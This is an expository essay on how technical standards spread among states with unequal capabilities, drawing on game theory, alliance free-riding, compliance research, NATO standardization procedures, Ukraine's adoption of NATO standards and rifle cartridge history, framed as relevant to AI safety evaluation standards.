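# How Technical Standards Get Adopted Across States with Unequal Capabilities, and What That Means for AI Safety Evaluation

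## What adopting a standard means, and why some states free-ride

A technical standard is a documented rule, specification or method meant for common and repeated use. Standards fix the size of a rifle cartridge, the gauge of a railway, the format in which computers exchange data and the steps by which a laboratory decides whether a chemical is toxic. Equipment, people and test results cross borders, and a shared standard lets one country use what another has built or checked. Many standards come from consensus bodies such as NATO's standardization boards or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which adopt a text when their members reach general agreement. Others are de facto standards, which arise when a leading state or firm already works in a particular way and the rest follow without prior formal agreement.

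Agreeing on a standard usually takes fewer resources than using it. Implementation requires national rules, purchases, training and inspection. These depend on a state's capability, meaning the staff, money, equipment, expertise and access it needs to write, apply or check a standard. Capability varies widely between states, so a standard that every member of a body has approved can be fully used in one country, partly used in another and not used in a third, perhaps because it has no laboratory. A state can also free-ride, which means benefiting from a shared good while leaving the expense and work to others.

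Governments now face this problem with advanced AI. An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. An evaluation standard is an agreed way to design, run and report such tests. It does not set limits on which results are acceptable. Many governments lack the specialist staff, computing power and access to AI systems that the more demanding evaluations need. Most of the research relevant to how such standards spread comes from earlier work by economists and political scientists on military alliances, trade, pollution and the radio spectrum.

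### The steps of adoption

A state can help draft a standard by sending engineers or officers to the meetings. It can then formally accept the finished text, often with reservations, which list the parts it will not implement or will not fully implement. NATO's *Standardization* (2022), for example, defines a standardization agreement as one that commits members to a standard "in whole or in part, with or without reservation". National rules follow, such as a law, a purchasing requirement or a laboratory manual, and then people do what the rules require. Finally, outsiders may verify the practice, as auditors do when they score national aviation authorities.

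These steps can be far apart. In an invented example, twenty states belong to a body that agrees on a test for whether rechargeable batteries catch fire in transport.

| Step | States | Share of all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in drafting | 7 | 35% |
| Accepted the standard formally | 18 | 90% |
| Accepted it without reservations | 14 | 70% |
| Wrote it into national rules | 13 | 65% |
| Run the test on real shipments | 8 | 40% |
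| Passed an outside inspection | 4 | 20% |

The body's secretariat could report 90% adoption and an insurer 40%, and both would be right. A state can also take a later step without having taken an earlier one. Suppose one of the eight states that run the test never accepted the standard, but its factories run the test because they sell batteries to a neighbour that demands it. Then only seven of the eighteen formal adopters, or 39%, practise what they accepted. The inspection figure also depends on the denominator. If the inspectors visited five states and passed four, the pass rate is 80% of those inspected but 20% of the membership, and nobody knows much about the other fifteen.

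The widest gap tends to be between national rules and practice. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) explains why by comparing two treaty promises. A ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere concerns only what governments themselves do, and any government, however poor, can refrain from testing. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% concerns power stations and drivers, so the state has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them. That takes scientific judgment, competent officials and money. The state may count as "in compliance" once it has taken the formal steps, whether or not emissions fall. Technical standards mostly resemble the sulphur promise, since manufacturers, laboratories and operators do the work. Large changes also take years, so measuring compliance at any one moment can mislead.

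### Why capable states often get their way

Before anyone can adopt a standard, someone has to choose which one. In the example below, two states, A and B, each choose between two rival standards, X and Y. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 4, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Both states do better if they adopt the same standard, but A prefers X and B prefers Y. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive coordination game. In *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*, the political scientist Farrell (2024) connects it with Jack Knight's argument that power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think.

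With these payoffs, that can happen without a threat or a bribe because X is A's best choice whatever B does. If B uses X, A gets 4 from X and 0 from Y. If B uses Y, A gets 3 from X and 2 from Y. B can work out that A will use X, which leaves B with 2 from using X and 1 from using Y. Both end up on X, although matching on Y would have produced the same total of 6.

This result depends on the 3, A's payoff from using X alone. If both payoffs in that cell were 0, A would rather join B on Y than use X alone. Matching on X and matching on Y would then both be stable, and the payoffs wouldn't determine which one the states reach. In the one equilibrium where the two states choose independently and at random, they choose different standards five times in nine. Each can expect about 1.33, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's preferred standard at the start. A consensus body is useful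 in this case because it lets the two states settle the choice before either spends money. If A really does get 3 from using X alone, the body may only record what A was going to do anyway. That payoff can come from a large home market, an army that fights without partners, or a laboratory that needs nobody else's data.

In 1991, the political scientist Stephen Krasner found this pattern in global communications. States saw the mutual gains but disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no state can gain without another losing. Their interests and relative power explain the results. States built formal regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no single state could decide alone how to divide the gains, but not for broadcasting or remote sensing, where power was lopsided and the parties disagreed on basic principles.

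Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the world*, made the point more sharply, with European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement as the main cases. The states that gain from a new arrangement hold what Gruber calls "go-it-alone power" when many of them would still benefit if the losers stayed out. A state's signature therefore doesn't show that the arrangement made it better off. Suppose B had been earning 2.5 under an older arrangement that ended when A moved to X. B now gets 2 by joining and 1 by staying out, so it joins, even though it is worse off than before, and the adoption statistics count it as a willing member. Rosecrance's review, *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join such institutions, but rejects the book's explanation of why the institutions have grown in number and strength.

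The game leaves out a lot. For example, B might offer A a concession on another issue in return for Y, or the two might take turns getting their preferred standard when they negotiate again. But the game does show why unanimous acceptance is weak evidence that a standard suits everyone who accepted it.

### Free-riding on shared work

In compensation, B gets a working standard that it did not pay to develop. *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, by the economists Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), is the classic account of who pays for such shared goods. They wanted to know why NATO's larger members spent a bigger share of their income on defence than the smaller ones did, even though many of the smaller ones were nearer the front line. They argued that this happened because defence against a common enemy is a public good, not because of the allies' moral character. Once such a defence exists, it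 covers every ally, and one more ally can usually share in it at little extra cost. Each ally pays in full for what it adds but receives only part of the benefit.

Let Q be the total effort that all states put into a shared good, such as a set of test methods. Each state's benefit is v × ln(Q), where v is how much the state values the good, so each further unit of effort helps less than the one before. A state gives up 1 unit of benefit for each unit of effort it supplies. One more unit is worth about v/Q to a state, so the state keeps adding effort until v/Q falls to 1, which happens when Q equals v.

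Suppose the larger state has a v of 8 and the smaller state a v of 2. If the smaller state starts by supplying 2 units, the larger one tops the total up to 8. The last unit is then worth only 2/8, or 0.25, to the smaller state but still costs it 1, so it cuts back. The larger state still wants a total of 8, so it fills the gap, until it supplies all 8 units and the smaller state supplies none. Another unit would then be worth (8 + 2)/8, or 1.25, to the two states together, which is more than its cost of 1. They would do best jointly at a total of 10.

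In this example, the unfairness is more striking than the waste. By stopping at 8 instead of 10, the pair loses about 0.23, or roughly a quarter of one unit of effort. The waste grows quickly with more small states. With ten of them and the one larger state, the joint optimum rises to 28, while the supply stays at 8.

In the theory, the "larger" state is the one that values the good more, whatever the country's size. A state that values the good highly may still hold back if it can commit first. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when partners value a good almost equally, the first to move can supply nothing and leave the work to the other. In the calculation above, a state with a value of 8 would gain by doing this if its partner's value were 6, but not if it were 2, because that partner would produce too little.

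Olson and Zeckhauser tested their prediction on fourteen NATO members in 1964. The rank correlation between a country's national product and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, which is statistically significant but moderate. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal, second smallest by national product, spent 7.7%, more than any ally except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and even a small ally has a reason to spend on defence when it gains a private benefit. Among 97 United Nations members in 1961, larger economies also tended to do better at paying their assessed contributions, with a correlation of 0.40.

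But when NATO members had agreed in advance to split the cost of each addition, as they did for shared depots and pipelines, the smaller allies gave a larger share of their income than the big ones (a correlation of −0.54). Part of the reason, as Olson and Zeckhauser note, is that the facilities stood on the territory of continental European members and eventually became theirs. Still, the example supports splitting the cost of additions. If the larger state pays 80% of the cost of every unit beyond the eighth and the smaller state pays 20%, both want a total of exactly 10. For the two extra units, the smaller state pays 0.40 for a benefit of about 0.45, and the larger pays 1.60 for about 1.79. If they had split the whole bill in that ratio, the smaller state would have been worse off and had good reason to refuse.

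The same logic applies to writing standards and running tests, although the correlations found for defence budgets can't be assumed to hold there. Once a state has drafted a method or tested a product, another can reuse the text or the result with almost no burden on the provider. Some members of the international arrangement for computer-security certificates accept other members' certificates and issue none. This free-riding does the provider little harm. The main harms are that some work never gets done because no single state values it enough, and that the free-rider misses what it would have learned by doing the work itself. The free-rider also gives up influence. Olson and Zeckhauser observe that an ally may supply extra forces in exchange for more say over alliance policy, and a state that pays for the drafting can likewise steer the choice between X and Y.

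### When the weakest member sets the level

By contrast, a state free-rides on compliance when it benefits from the safety that other states' compliance creates without doing the work itself. In the calculation above, one state's effort could substitute for another's, but in practice it often cannot.

The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for how individual efforts combine. Under the ordinary rule, they add up. Under the best-shot rule, only the greatest effort counts, as when one laboratory finds a reliable test and solves the problem for everyone. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort sets the level for everyone. Hirshleifer illustrated this last rule with an island called Anarchia, which the blog post *flooding and weak link game* (2012) retells with four landowners. Each builds the dyke along one stretch of coast, and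 if three build high but the fourth builds low, the whole island floods.

Hirshleifer concluded that supply falls short by less under the weakest-link rule than in the ordinary case, because nobody can rely on a neighbour's dyke, and by more under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in the laboratory. The results strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free-riding would be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

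This optimistic result depends on the members being alike. In Varian's version of the model, identical parties reach the joint optimum under the weakest-link rule without outside help, provided they settle on the best of several stable outcomes, but unequal parties fall short of it. In the earlier example, the two states had values of 8 and 2. If safety depends on the lower of their two efforts, the smaller state stops at 2. The larger one would go to 8 if its partner matched it, but any effort above 2 is wasted, so it stops there too. The joint optimum is 5 each, and by falling short of it the pair loses about 3.16, almost fourteen times what it lost when efforts added up. Adding members makes the problem worse, because each newcomer may set a new minimum.

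With the same numbers, the larger state has a selfish reason to help. Moving from 2 to 5 would leave the smaller state worse off by about 1.17 and the larger one better off by about 4.33. If the larger state gave the smaller one cash, equipment or training worth between those two amounts, both would be better off. The larger state has no such reason to help when the smaller one only reuses a test report.

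Varian also considers penalties. Where efforts add up, it is enough to make the party that can prevent failure most cheaply pay for the harm. That does not always work under the weakest-link rule, where a negligence rule is better. A negligence rule sets a level of due care and charges the costs of a failure to whoever fell below it. A safety standard with a penalty is very close to this. Publishing the required level also gives everyone the same target, which helps because many matching levels of effort are stable under the weakest-link rule, including very low ones.

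AI safety evaluation probably has some of each structure. A good published test method can serve any government that has the means to run it, which is close to best-shot. A dangerous system that one country lets through without proper testing may harm others, and for that risk the strictest evaluator's effort does not make up for the laxest one's.

### Lack of capacity or lack of incentive

The weakest member may fall short because it gains little from safety or because effort is a heavy burden for it. In Varian's model, a state's effort depends only on the ratio of that gain to that burden. A state that values safety at 8 and bears a burden of 4 for each unit of effort will stop at 2, as will a state that values safety at 2 and bears a burden of 1. The two look the same from outside, but the first needs engineers and laboratories, while the second needs a reason to care. Scholars of international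 law and politics have argued over which kind best describes most states that fall short of their agreements.

Chayes and Chayes hold that states rarely violate treaties deliberately, because they negotiate them at length, agree only to what suits them reasonably well, and then leave the rules to officials who habitually follow rules. When a state's practice departs from the text, Chayes and Chayes look first for ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take. Their best evidence on capacity comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half the members had fully complied with the requirement to report their annual consumption. An expert group set up by the parties recognized that the great majority of the non-reporting states were developing countries, and that most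 of them could not comply without technical help. Wealthy states can fail to control exports too. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and the ability to control such exports were presumably at their highest.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but argue that this proves little. They compare states to school orchestras that lose most of their rehearsal time and still make few mistakes because they have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which agreements to make. If they avoid those that would tempt them to cheat, compliance will be high and enforcement will look unnecessary because the agreements require so little. Compliance rates therefore don't measure what Downs and colleagues call depth, which is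 how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

They illustrate the link between depth and punishment with a model of two states that would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. A pact to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each side answers cheating with two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and so need longer retaliation, and beyond a cut of about 37% even permanent retaliation is not enough. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, such as how much states care about the future, but the finding that deeper cuts need longer retaliation depends on them much less.

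The evidence from actual cases is more mixed than either side suggests. On the Montreal Protocol, Downs and colleagues point out that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, which suggests a shallow agreement. This is compatible with the evidence on reporting, because states may have promised cuts they were ready to make anyway and still lacked the people to count the chemicals. Fisheries support the incentive side more clearly. States complied poorly for years with the weakly enforced rules of eleven international fisheries commissions, and the frequent offenders included developed states that were capable of the monitoring. They saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while others ignored the limits. Arms control is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because the treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. They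 reply that the cuts were measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. That is plausible, but it also shows how hard depth is to measure. Chayes and Chayes concede that a general tendency to comply is a working assumption that nobody can verify statistically.

Why a state falls short of a technical standard depends a good deal on the game. In a coordination game such as the one between A and B, a state gains nothing by secretly departing from the standard once the others use it. If it falls short, it more likely lacks capacity, and help should work. But when a safety standard costs money to follow and its benefits go largely to foreigners, states have a lasting incentive to free-ride that a training programme alone will not remove.

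International rules on oil tankers show how changing a standard can improve compliance. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization began requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry, yet compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could check a tanker's certificate in port, and ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked one, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Scholars on the Chayes side cite the case because the new rule made violations easy to see. Downs and colleagues cite it because ports could act against violators, and they doubt that visibility would have achieved much if a ship without the tanks could still have unloaded.

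## NATO standardization agreements

For every standardization agreement (STANAG), NATO asks each member whether it will use the standard, by what date and with what exceptions. The answers distinguish formal acceptance from use more clearly than a yes-or-no vote would, but they depend on what governments choose to report. The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (AAP-03, 2022) sets out the rules and keeps the process of the 2018 edition.

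A STANAG is a covering document that records what members have agreed to do and lists one or more separate standards containing the technical content. NATO uses STANAGs for standards that help forces operate together. It issues nonbinding recommendations for other useful practices concerning equipment.

### From requirement to review

Suppose allied navies find on an exercise that they cannot recharge one another's uncrewed boats because the connectors differ. Any interested party can submit a proposal that describes the problem, its effect on joint operations, a possible solution and the urgency. The proposal goes to the tasking authority, the NATO committee responsible for that field, whose staff ask every ally whether it recognizes the problem, supports the solution and will help to develop it. If the replies don't confirm both a need and the capacity to do the work, the committee can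 drop the proposal. Requirements can also come from higher levels, such as a summit or NATO's defence planning process. Allies have already endorsed those requirements, so the committee can decide only how to meet them.

Once a project is approved, the committee names a working group and a custodian, who leads the drafting. It also sets the promulgation criteria, which define the support required before NATO formally issues the standard. AAP-03 does not prescribe a fixed number of ratifications. The committee considers which allies contribute most to the capability in question, so if five navies own nearly all the uncrewed boats, it could make their support a condition. That would give capable states a formal advantage, in addition to whatever they gain from being able to act alone.

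The working group first looks for an existing standard from outside NATO, preferably a civil one. If it finds none, it tries to modify a NATO standard. If that fails, it looks for a civil standards body to develop one with, and it writes a new standard itself only if it can't find a partner. The custodian circulates drafts until the group agrees on a final text. The custodian also drafts the STANAG, which lists the actions allies should take to complete implementation. For the connector, these might be to change the navy's technical specifications, require the connector in purchasing contracts and test it on delivery.

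The Standardization Office then sends both texts to the allies for ratification. Each ally should work out which of its armed services the standard affects, what it would have to buy, rewrite or teach, and whether it has the resources. If the responses meet the criteria and nobody objects, the office gives the allies ten more working days to object. If none does, it promulgates the standard, which takes effect at once or, if everyone has to switch together, on a common date. An ally that missed the deadline still has to respond, but AAP-03 sets no penalty for failing to do so.

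Urgent standards can take a faster route that requires only that no ally object. In principle, such a standard could take effect before any ally had promised to use it. The committee must review it within two years and may cancel it if it has not met further criteria set at the start.

After NATO promulgates a standard, each ally reports when its navy, army, air force and other services intend to implement it, and when they have done so. Allies assess their own implementation, and AAP-03 suggests questions for them to consider, such as whether the standard has entered doctrine and training, whether anyone has tested it, and whether forces use it only on multinational operations. Committees monitor the reports and can "encourage" allies to do more, but AAP-03 gives them no power to impose sanctions. If an ally finds it cannot do what it promised, it updates its response.

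The committee reviews each standard at least every five years, considering allies' reservations. It can approve minor amendments itself. A change that affects users results in a new edition, which the allies must ratify, so an ally with a perfect record on one edition may have given no response to the next. Some agreements have gone through many editions. *Oznámení č. 3/2026* (2026), from the Czech defence standards office (Úřad pro obrannou standardizaci, katalogizaci a ověřování jakosti), lists the thirtieth edition of the agreement on anti-submarine warfare tactics among its new entries for December 2025.

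### The six national responses

An ally that answers a ratification request has six options.

| Response | What the ally is telling NATO | Counts towards promulgation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | It agrees fully and gives a date | Yes |
| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | It agrees in general and gives a date, but will not implement some parts, or not in full | Yes |
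| Ratifying, future implementation | It agrees fully but cannot give a date | Yes |
| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | It agrees in general, with exceptions, and cannot give a date | Yes |
| Not ratifying | It does not agree, and must explain whether it objects to the standard or merely cannot implement it | No, and an objection stops the process |
| Not participating | It has no involvement with the capability, cannot staff the document, or does not wish to take part | No |

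Sixteen allies could meet a criterion of sixteen ratifications without any of them having set a date for implementing the agreement. An agreement can therefore have many ratifications and still go unused in the near future.

"Not participating" is the least informative answer. A landlocked country with no navy could give it about the boat connector, as could a country whose one standards officer had no time to read the draft, or a country that would rather leave the matter to others. The ally may explain its answer but does not have to, and without an explanation readers cannot tell whether it lacked capacity or incentive. That distinction is central to Chayes and Chayes's dispute with Downs and colleagues.

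Allies can attach reservations and comments to their answers. A reservation limits what the ally will do, such as a navy's declaration that it will fit a new connector only to boats bought after 2030. A comment is any other remark, such as a note that a drawing uses an outdated term. Reservations can matter a great deal in practice. For 155 mm artillery shells, some allies have reserved the right to depart from the agreed standard.

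Greece's procedure shows how a government might choose among the six. Myriounis (2018), in *Monitoring STANAG Implementation*, a presentation by the standardization manager of the Greek defence staff, describes four steps for the experts who assess a new agreement:

1. **Capability.** They ask whether the standard relates to something that Greek forces can do or plan to do. If it doesn't, Greece answers "not participating".
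2. **Interoperability.** They check whether the standard meets a validated requirement for working with other forces.
3. **Impact.** They look for a way to implement it and work out the consequences for command structure, doctrine, organization, training, technology, budgets, law and intellectual property. A partial solution leads to reservations. If there is no solution, Greece does not ratify.
4. **Programming.** They try to forecast a date. With a date, the answer is "ratifying and implementing", and without one it is "ratifying, future implementation".

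A navy might want the boat connector but be unable to afford to refit its old boats and not know when it will buy new ones. Under these steps, it would answer "ratifying, future implementation, with reservations". NATO would count that answer in favour of promulgation, even though the navy had not changed any of its boats.

The procedure is sensible but takes a lot of work. *Ukraine and NATO Standards* (Getmanchuk and Fakhurdinova, 2021) cites NATO's own list for a figure of 1,066 agreements in force in January 2021. Reviewing each one every five years would mean more than 200 reviews a year. Many reviews leave the text unchanged or change only details, but every ally has to consult its experts again on each new edition, and a small defence ministry receives the same documents as a large one.

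Implementing the standard costs far more than answering the request. One of Myriounis's slides puts the cost of interoperability at up to 40% of the budget for buying and maintaining military systems, but doesn't show how the figure was calculated. Greek planners try to reduce the burden by writing standards into purchases from the start. Myriounis gives the example of Mode 5, a version of the radio signals that aircraft and ships use to identify one another as friendly. NATO treated Mode 5 as a major requirement in its 2017 planning, and a STANAG specifies how it works, so planners can require it before the equipment exists.

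### Implementation reports and attendance

In the late 2010s, when NATO had 29 members, eleven of its joint doctrine publications had a total of 105 implementation reports out of a possible 319, or about a third. The number per publication ranged from 5 for oceanographic support to 14 for the deployment of forces.

Time probably explains part of the gap. The three publications issued by 2015 had nearly 13 reports each on average, the five from 2016 had about 9, and the three from 2017 and 2018 had 7. But time does not explain all of it, because 15 of the 29 allies still had no report on the oldest publication, which dated from 2008.

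An ally's officers may teach and follow a doctrine even if nobody at the ministry has reported its implementation. Some allies may also have no use for a particular publication, especially one on oceanography. Conversely, an ally can report implementation when it has changed its manuals but not its practice. The reports therefore show little more than that NATO did not know whether most allies were using most of these publications.

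Attendance was also uneven at meetings of the military boards that oversee the standards. In 2018, each of six boards had between 4 and 11 allies that missed more than half of its meetings. That makes 48 of the 174 possible combinations of ally and board, or 28%.

Allies may be absent because they are free-riding, as Olson and Zeckhauser's model predicts, or because they have too few standards officers to send one to every board, however much they value the work. Small allies would be absent under either explanation, so a breakdown by country size would not be enough to distinguish the two. That would also require data on how many qualified people each ally had and whether the absent allies went on to use the standards.

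The attendance totals do not identify the absent allies, but some figures on implementation by country are public. According to figures that Getmanchuk and Fakhurdinova obtained from Ukraine's defence ministry, Germany had implemented 91% of NATO standards by early 2021, the United Kingdom 83%, France and Norway 81% each, and Canada 76%. Albania had implemented 29%, Montenegro 22% and North Macedonia less than 1%.

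Larger allies rank higher in this selection, but this is weak evidence that size is the cause. Norway has a small population and matches France. The three countries at the bottom are poorer than the others and also joined much later, Albania in 2009, Montenegro in 2017 and North Macedonia in March 2020, less than a year before the count. North Macedonia's figure may reflect how recently it started filing responses more than how its soldiers work. The numbers are also second-hand, and the ministry's method is unknown, so a difference of a few points between two countries means little.

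### Measuring whether forces can work together

Standards are a means to interoperability, the ability of forces to act together, so even a complete set of implementation reports would not show whether NATO had achieved it. Deni, MacLeod and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* that after decades of effort the alliance still cannot measure interoperability in a way that allows comparison between countries and over time. Several of them had worked on a NATO research project on this problem.

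NATO distinguishes technical, procedural and human interoperability. For example, radios that connect French observers to Spanish artillery are little use if the two armies have different rules on who may authorize a strike, or if the operators do not share a language. NATO also has a scale of interoperability from 0, where forces cannot work together, through 1 ("deconflicted") and 2 ("compatible"), to 3, where they are fully integrated. A higher level is not always better, since forces delivering aid after a flood may only need to avoid interfering with one another.

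NATO has plenty of raw material for measurement. Its exercises generate large amounts of data, and its lessons-learned database has several hundred entries on interoperability. But the data has no standard format, and there is no structured way to extract the lessons. People also tend to submit lessons when something has gone wrong, so the database over-represents failures.

Some allies have built their own measurement tools. The British Army developed and tested one, then stopped for lack of resources, which suggests that limited capability restricts measurement even in a large military power. The US Army's tool is the most mature. Trained observers answer questions about an exercise, and a spreadsheet turns the answers into scores for areas such as intelligence or command.

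Deni and colleagues considered whether NATO could adopt the American tool unchanged, and found problems well beyond its vocabulary. The US Army controls the questions and could change them without consulting anyone. Many of the questions assume one lead nation and one partner, although several allies often work together as equals. The tool was made for armies, so an observer might mark a ship's data link as missing when the crew had switched off the transmitter to avoid detection. The scoring is also inconsistent. Most questions have four possible levels, but others are yes-or-no or allow several answers, and the tool combines them into totals that have no clear meaning. Relying on liaison officers lowers the score on most questions but is required for the top mark on a few.

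Assessment would remain politically difficult even with a better questionnaire. Countries may behave differently when they know someone is assessing them, and may resist formal scores that could make them look bad. Commanders sometimes also object to assessments of their working relationships. An ally that wants help has a reason to reveal its weaknesses, but may not want its adversaries or voters to see them.

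Deni and colleagues propose that NATO agree on a common data format instead of a common tool. Allies could keep their own questions and software while recording what they asked, how and when, so that others could load and compare the results. This would avoid dependence on one country's tool, but a shared format alone would not make the results comparable, since two countries can use it to store answers to different questions. Users would still have to agree on what to measure, and assessors would need training to score the same event in the same way.

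### Ukraine's count of adopted standards

NATO invites partner countries to implement STANAGs, particularly if they plan to contribute to its operations, though partners do not ratify them. Ukraine has adopted more than most partners. It had adopted perhaps one or two dozen by 2014, when Russia first attacked it. The total rose to 196 standards and guidance documents by June 2019 and 292 by January 2021.

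According to Getmanchuk and Fakhurdinova, Ukraine adopted NATO standards without being a member because it wanted a more effective army that could work with NATO's, and because it wanted to join, an aim written into its constitution. Adopting the standards did not guarantee membership, but it made closer cooperation possible. NATO and Ukraine also agreed on lists of priorities, called Partnership Goals, which gave officials specific items to work through. Ukraine was in much the same position as B in the coordination game.

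Some of the changes had obvious practical value. Ukraine switched the colours on its staff maps, which had shown friendly forces in red and the enemy in blue, the reverse of NATO's practice. It also aligned its military ranks with those of NATO members. Each of these standards adds one to the total, the same as a technical specification that hardly anyone will consult.

The total is therefore a poor measure of how much has changed. In Ukraine, adoption means turning a NATO text into a national document, which Getmanchuk and Fakhurdinova describe as largely a bureaucratic procedure. Application is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to the standard, and they expect many agencies to ignore it unless ordered from above to apply it. They also list practical limits on capability, including a shortage of specialists who read English well and the cost of re-equipping factories.

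Ukraine's progress on the Partnership Goals looks different depending on the measure. By early 2021, it had processed 192 (88%) of the 219 documents on the list for 2018 to 2020. Those 192 include 128 it had implemented (58% of the list), 52 still under way, and 12 it had decided not to implement. In its last assessment of Ukraine before the pandemic, in 2019, NATO found progress in many areas but no goal fully achieved.

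Percentages are also unreliable because the denominator is uncertain. Ukraine's adoption rate was 27% if the 292 documents are divided by the 1,066 agreements in force, but about 15% if they are divided by the nearly 2,000 standards, since one agreement can cover several. The ministry reported 19% of agreements. A target of 100% would not be sensible either, because Ukraine has no use for standards on storing nuclear weapons or operating a navy in the Arctic.

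Despite this uncertainty, people use the numbers in political arguments. Ukrinform's *Ukraine has adopted more NATO standards than ten Allies* quotes Phillip Karber, the president of the Potomac Foundation, who claimed that Ukraine had adopted more standards than ten recent members combined and urged NATO to declare it ready for membership. If Albania and Montenegro are among the ten, his claim conflicts with the ministry's figures, which put each of them ahead of Ukraine.

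Later totals rose slowly and then fell. Bukvy's *7 NATO standards introduced within 2 past months* cites a ministry figure of 301 out of 1,135 at the end of 2023. During 2024, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Since early 2024, Defense Ministry adopts over 50 military standards* (2024), a deputy defence minister cited 190 standards from the Partnership Goals and 128 adopted on Ukraine's own initiative, which makes 318. The deputy minister still said that 219 had been requested under the goals, but with a deadline of 2025.

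An information sheet from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Інформаційний матеріал щодо запровадження стандартів та керівних документів НАТО* (2025), lists 339 adopted standards as of 15 May 2025. The ministry's next sheet lists 315 as of 1 July. The ministry did not explain the drop of 24. NATO may have cancelled or replaced some of these standards; when it cut down its list in 2020, it cancelled five that Ukraine had adopted. The ministry may also have moved some back into its unfinished work, which grew from 213 standards to 259. Both sheets list 353 standards as processed and 14 as rejected, but the adopted and rejected standards in the July sheet add up to only 329.

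Taken at face value, the totals mean that Ukraine gained just 23 standards between January 2021 and July 2025. Getmanchuk and Fakhurdinova had calculated that Ukraine would reach 90% of NATO's standards in 13 or 14 years if it kept up its pace from 2019 and 2020. Instead, the count almost stopped rising. But Ukrainian soldiers learned to use large quantities of allied weapons and ammunition during the war, so their ability to work with NATO forces very likely improved.

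Assessing units directly gives better evidence. In 2020 a Ukrainian special forces unit became the first from outside the alliance to pass NATO's certification for joint operations, and the following year it went on duty with the NATO Response Force. 112.ua's *NATO to Conduct First Full Interoperability Assessment of Ukraine in 2026* describes a plan for a broader assessment that year of how far the country has met its commitments to the alliance, which include a roadmap with 74 requirements. Getmanchuk, by then Ukraine's chargé d'affaires at NATO, explained the plan.

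## NATO rifle and artillery ammunition

NATO has standards for rifle cartridges and for 155 mm artillery shells, and its members adopt both voluntarily. Infantry from different allied armies can usually share ammunition, but a gun crew that receives an ally's shells may not know whether it can fire them safely or where they will land. This is partly because a rifle cartridge is a single sealed object, whereas gunners assemble an artillery round from four components: the shell, a fuze that makes it burst, a charge that propels it and a primer that ignites the charge. The allies also had different commercial interests in rifle ammunition than in artillery ammunition, and they pay for joint testing only of rifle cartridges.

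### Britain gives up its own cartridge

Allied armies fought the Second World War with incompatible weapons, so common calibres were among NATO's earliest aims. *How Churchill Paved the Way for NATO's Standard Ammunition* (Moss, 2016) describes the British and American candidates for the new rifle cartridge. In 1947 a British panel chose a .280-inch bullet for a cartridge with about half the recoil of Britain's existing one. The American cartridge had 40% more muzzle energy than the British .280 because conservatives in the US military would not sacrifice range or stopping power.

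Trials could not settle the matter because the two armies wanted different things. In 1950, the British bullet held its speed better in flight, while the American one had a longer range and was more accurate at a distance. At a public demonstration the following year, the new British rifle, the EM-2, fired 84 aimed shots a minute against 43 for the American M1. However, the M1 had been in service since before the Second World War and was not the rifle the Americans were developing.

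Britain's Labour government announced in April 1951 that it would adopt the EM-2. Winston Churchill, who returned as prime minister that October, tried both countries' new rifles in November and stopped firing the American one after eleven rounds because of the recoil. He didn't dispute his experts' technical conclusions, but he wanted a common pool of weapons on both sides of the Atlantic and told the experts he would not go ahead with the .280 alone. A meeting with President Truman in January 1952 made little progress. In 1953 NATO standardized the American cartridge, now called 7.62×51 mm, and Britain adopted it.

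This is close to the coordination game in which A uses X whatever B does. Britain had already chosen its own standard and then dropped it, because Churchill preferred a worse cartridge that every ally could supply to a better one that only Britain made. The United States then twice chose differently from its allies. Britain, Canada and several European countries bought a Belgian rifle, the FN FAL, to fire the new cartridge, but the United States built its own rifle, the M14. Within about a decade it concluded that the M14 was overpowered, and in 1964 it adopted the M16, which fires a smaller 5.56×45 mm cartridge.

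### The second calibre

In 1970 NATO set out to agree on a common rifle and a second rifle calibre, and it tested the candidates from 1977 to 1980. Arvidsson, who later chaired NATO's working group on infantry weapons, lists the candidates in *Weapons & Sensors*.

| Country | Calibre | Ammunition entered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.56 mm | XM777, designed for better penetration |
| Belgium | 5.56 mm | SS109, designed for better penetration |
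| France | 5.56 mm | F1, similar to the American M193 |
| Netherlands | 5.56 mm | M193 |
| United Kingdom | 4.85 mm | A new British round |
| West Germany | 4.7 mm | A new round without a cartridge case |

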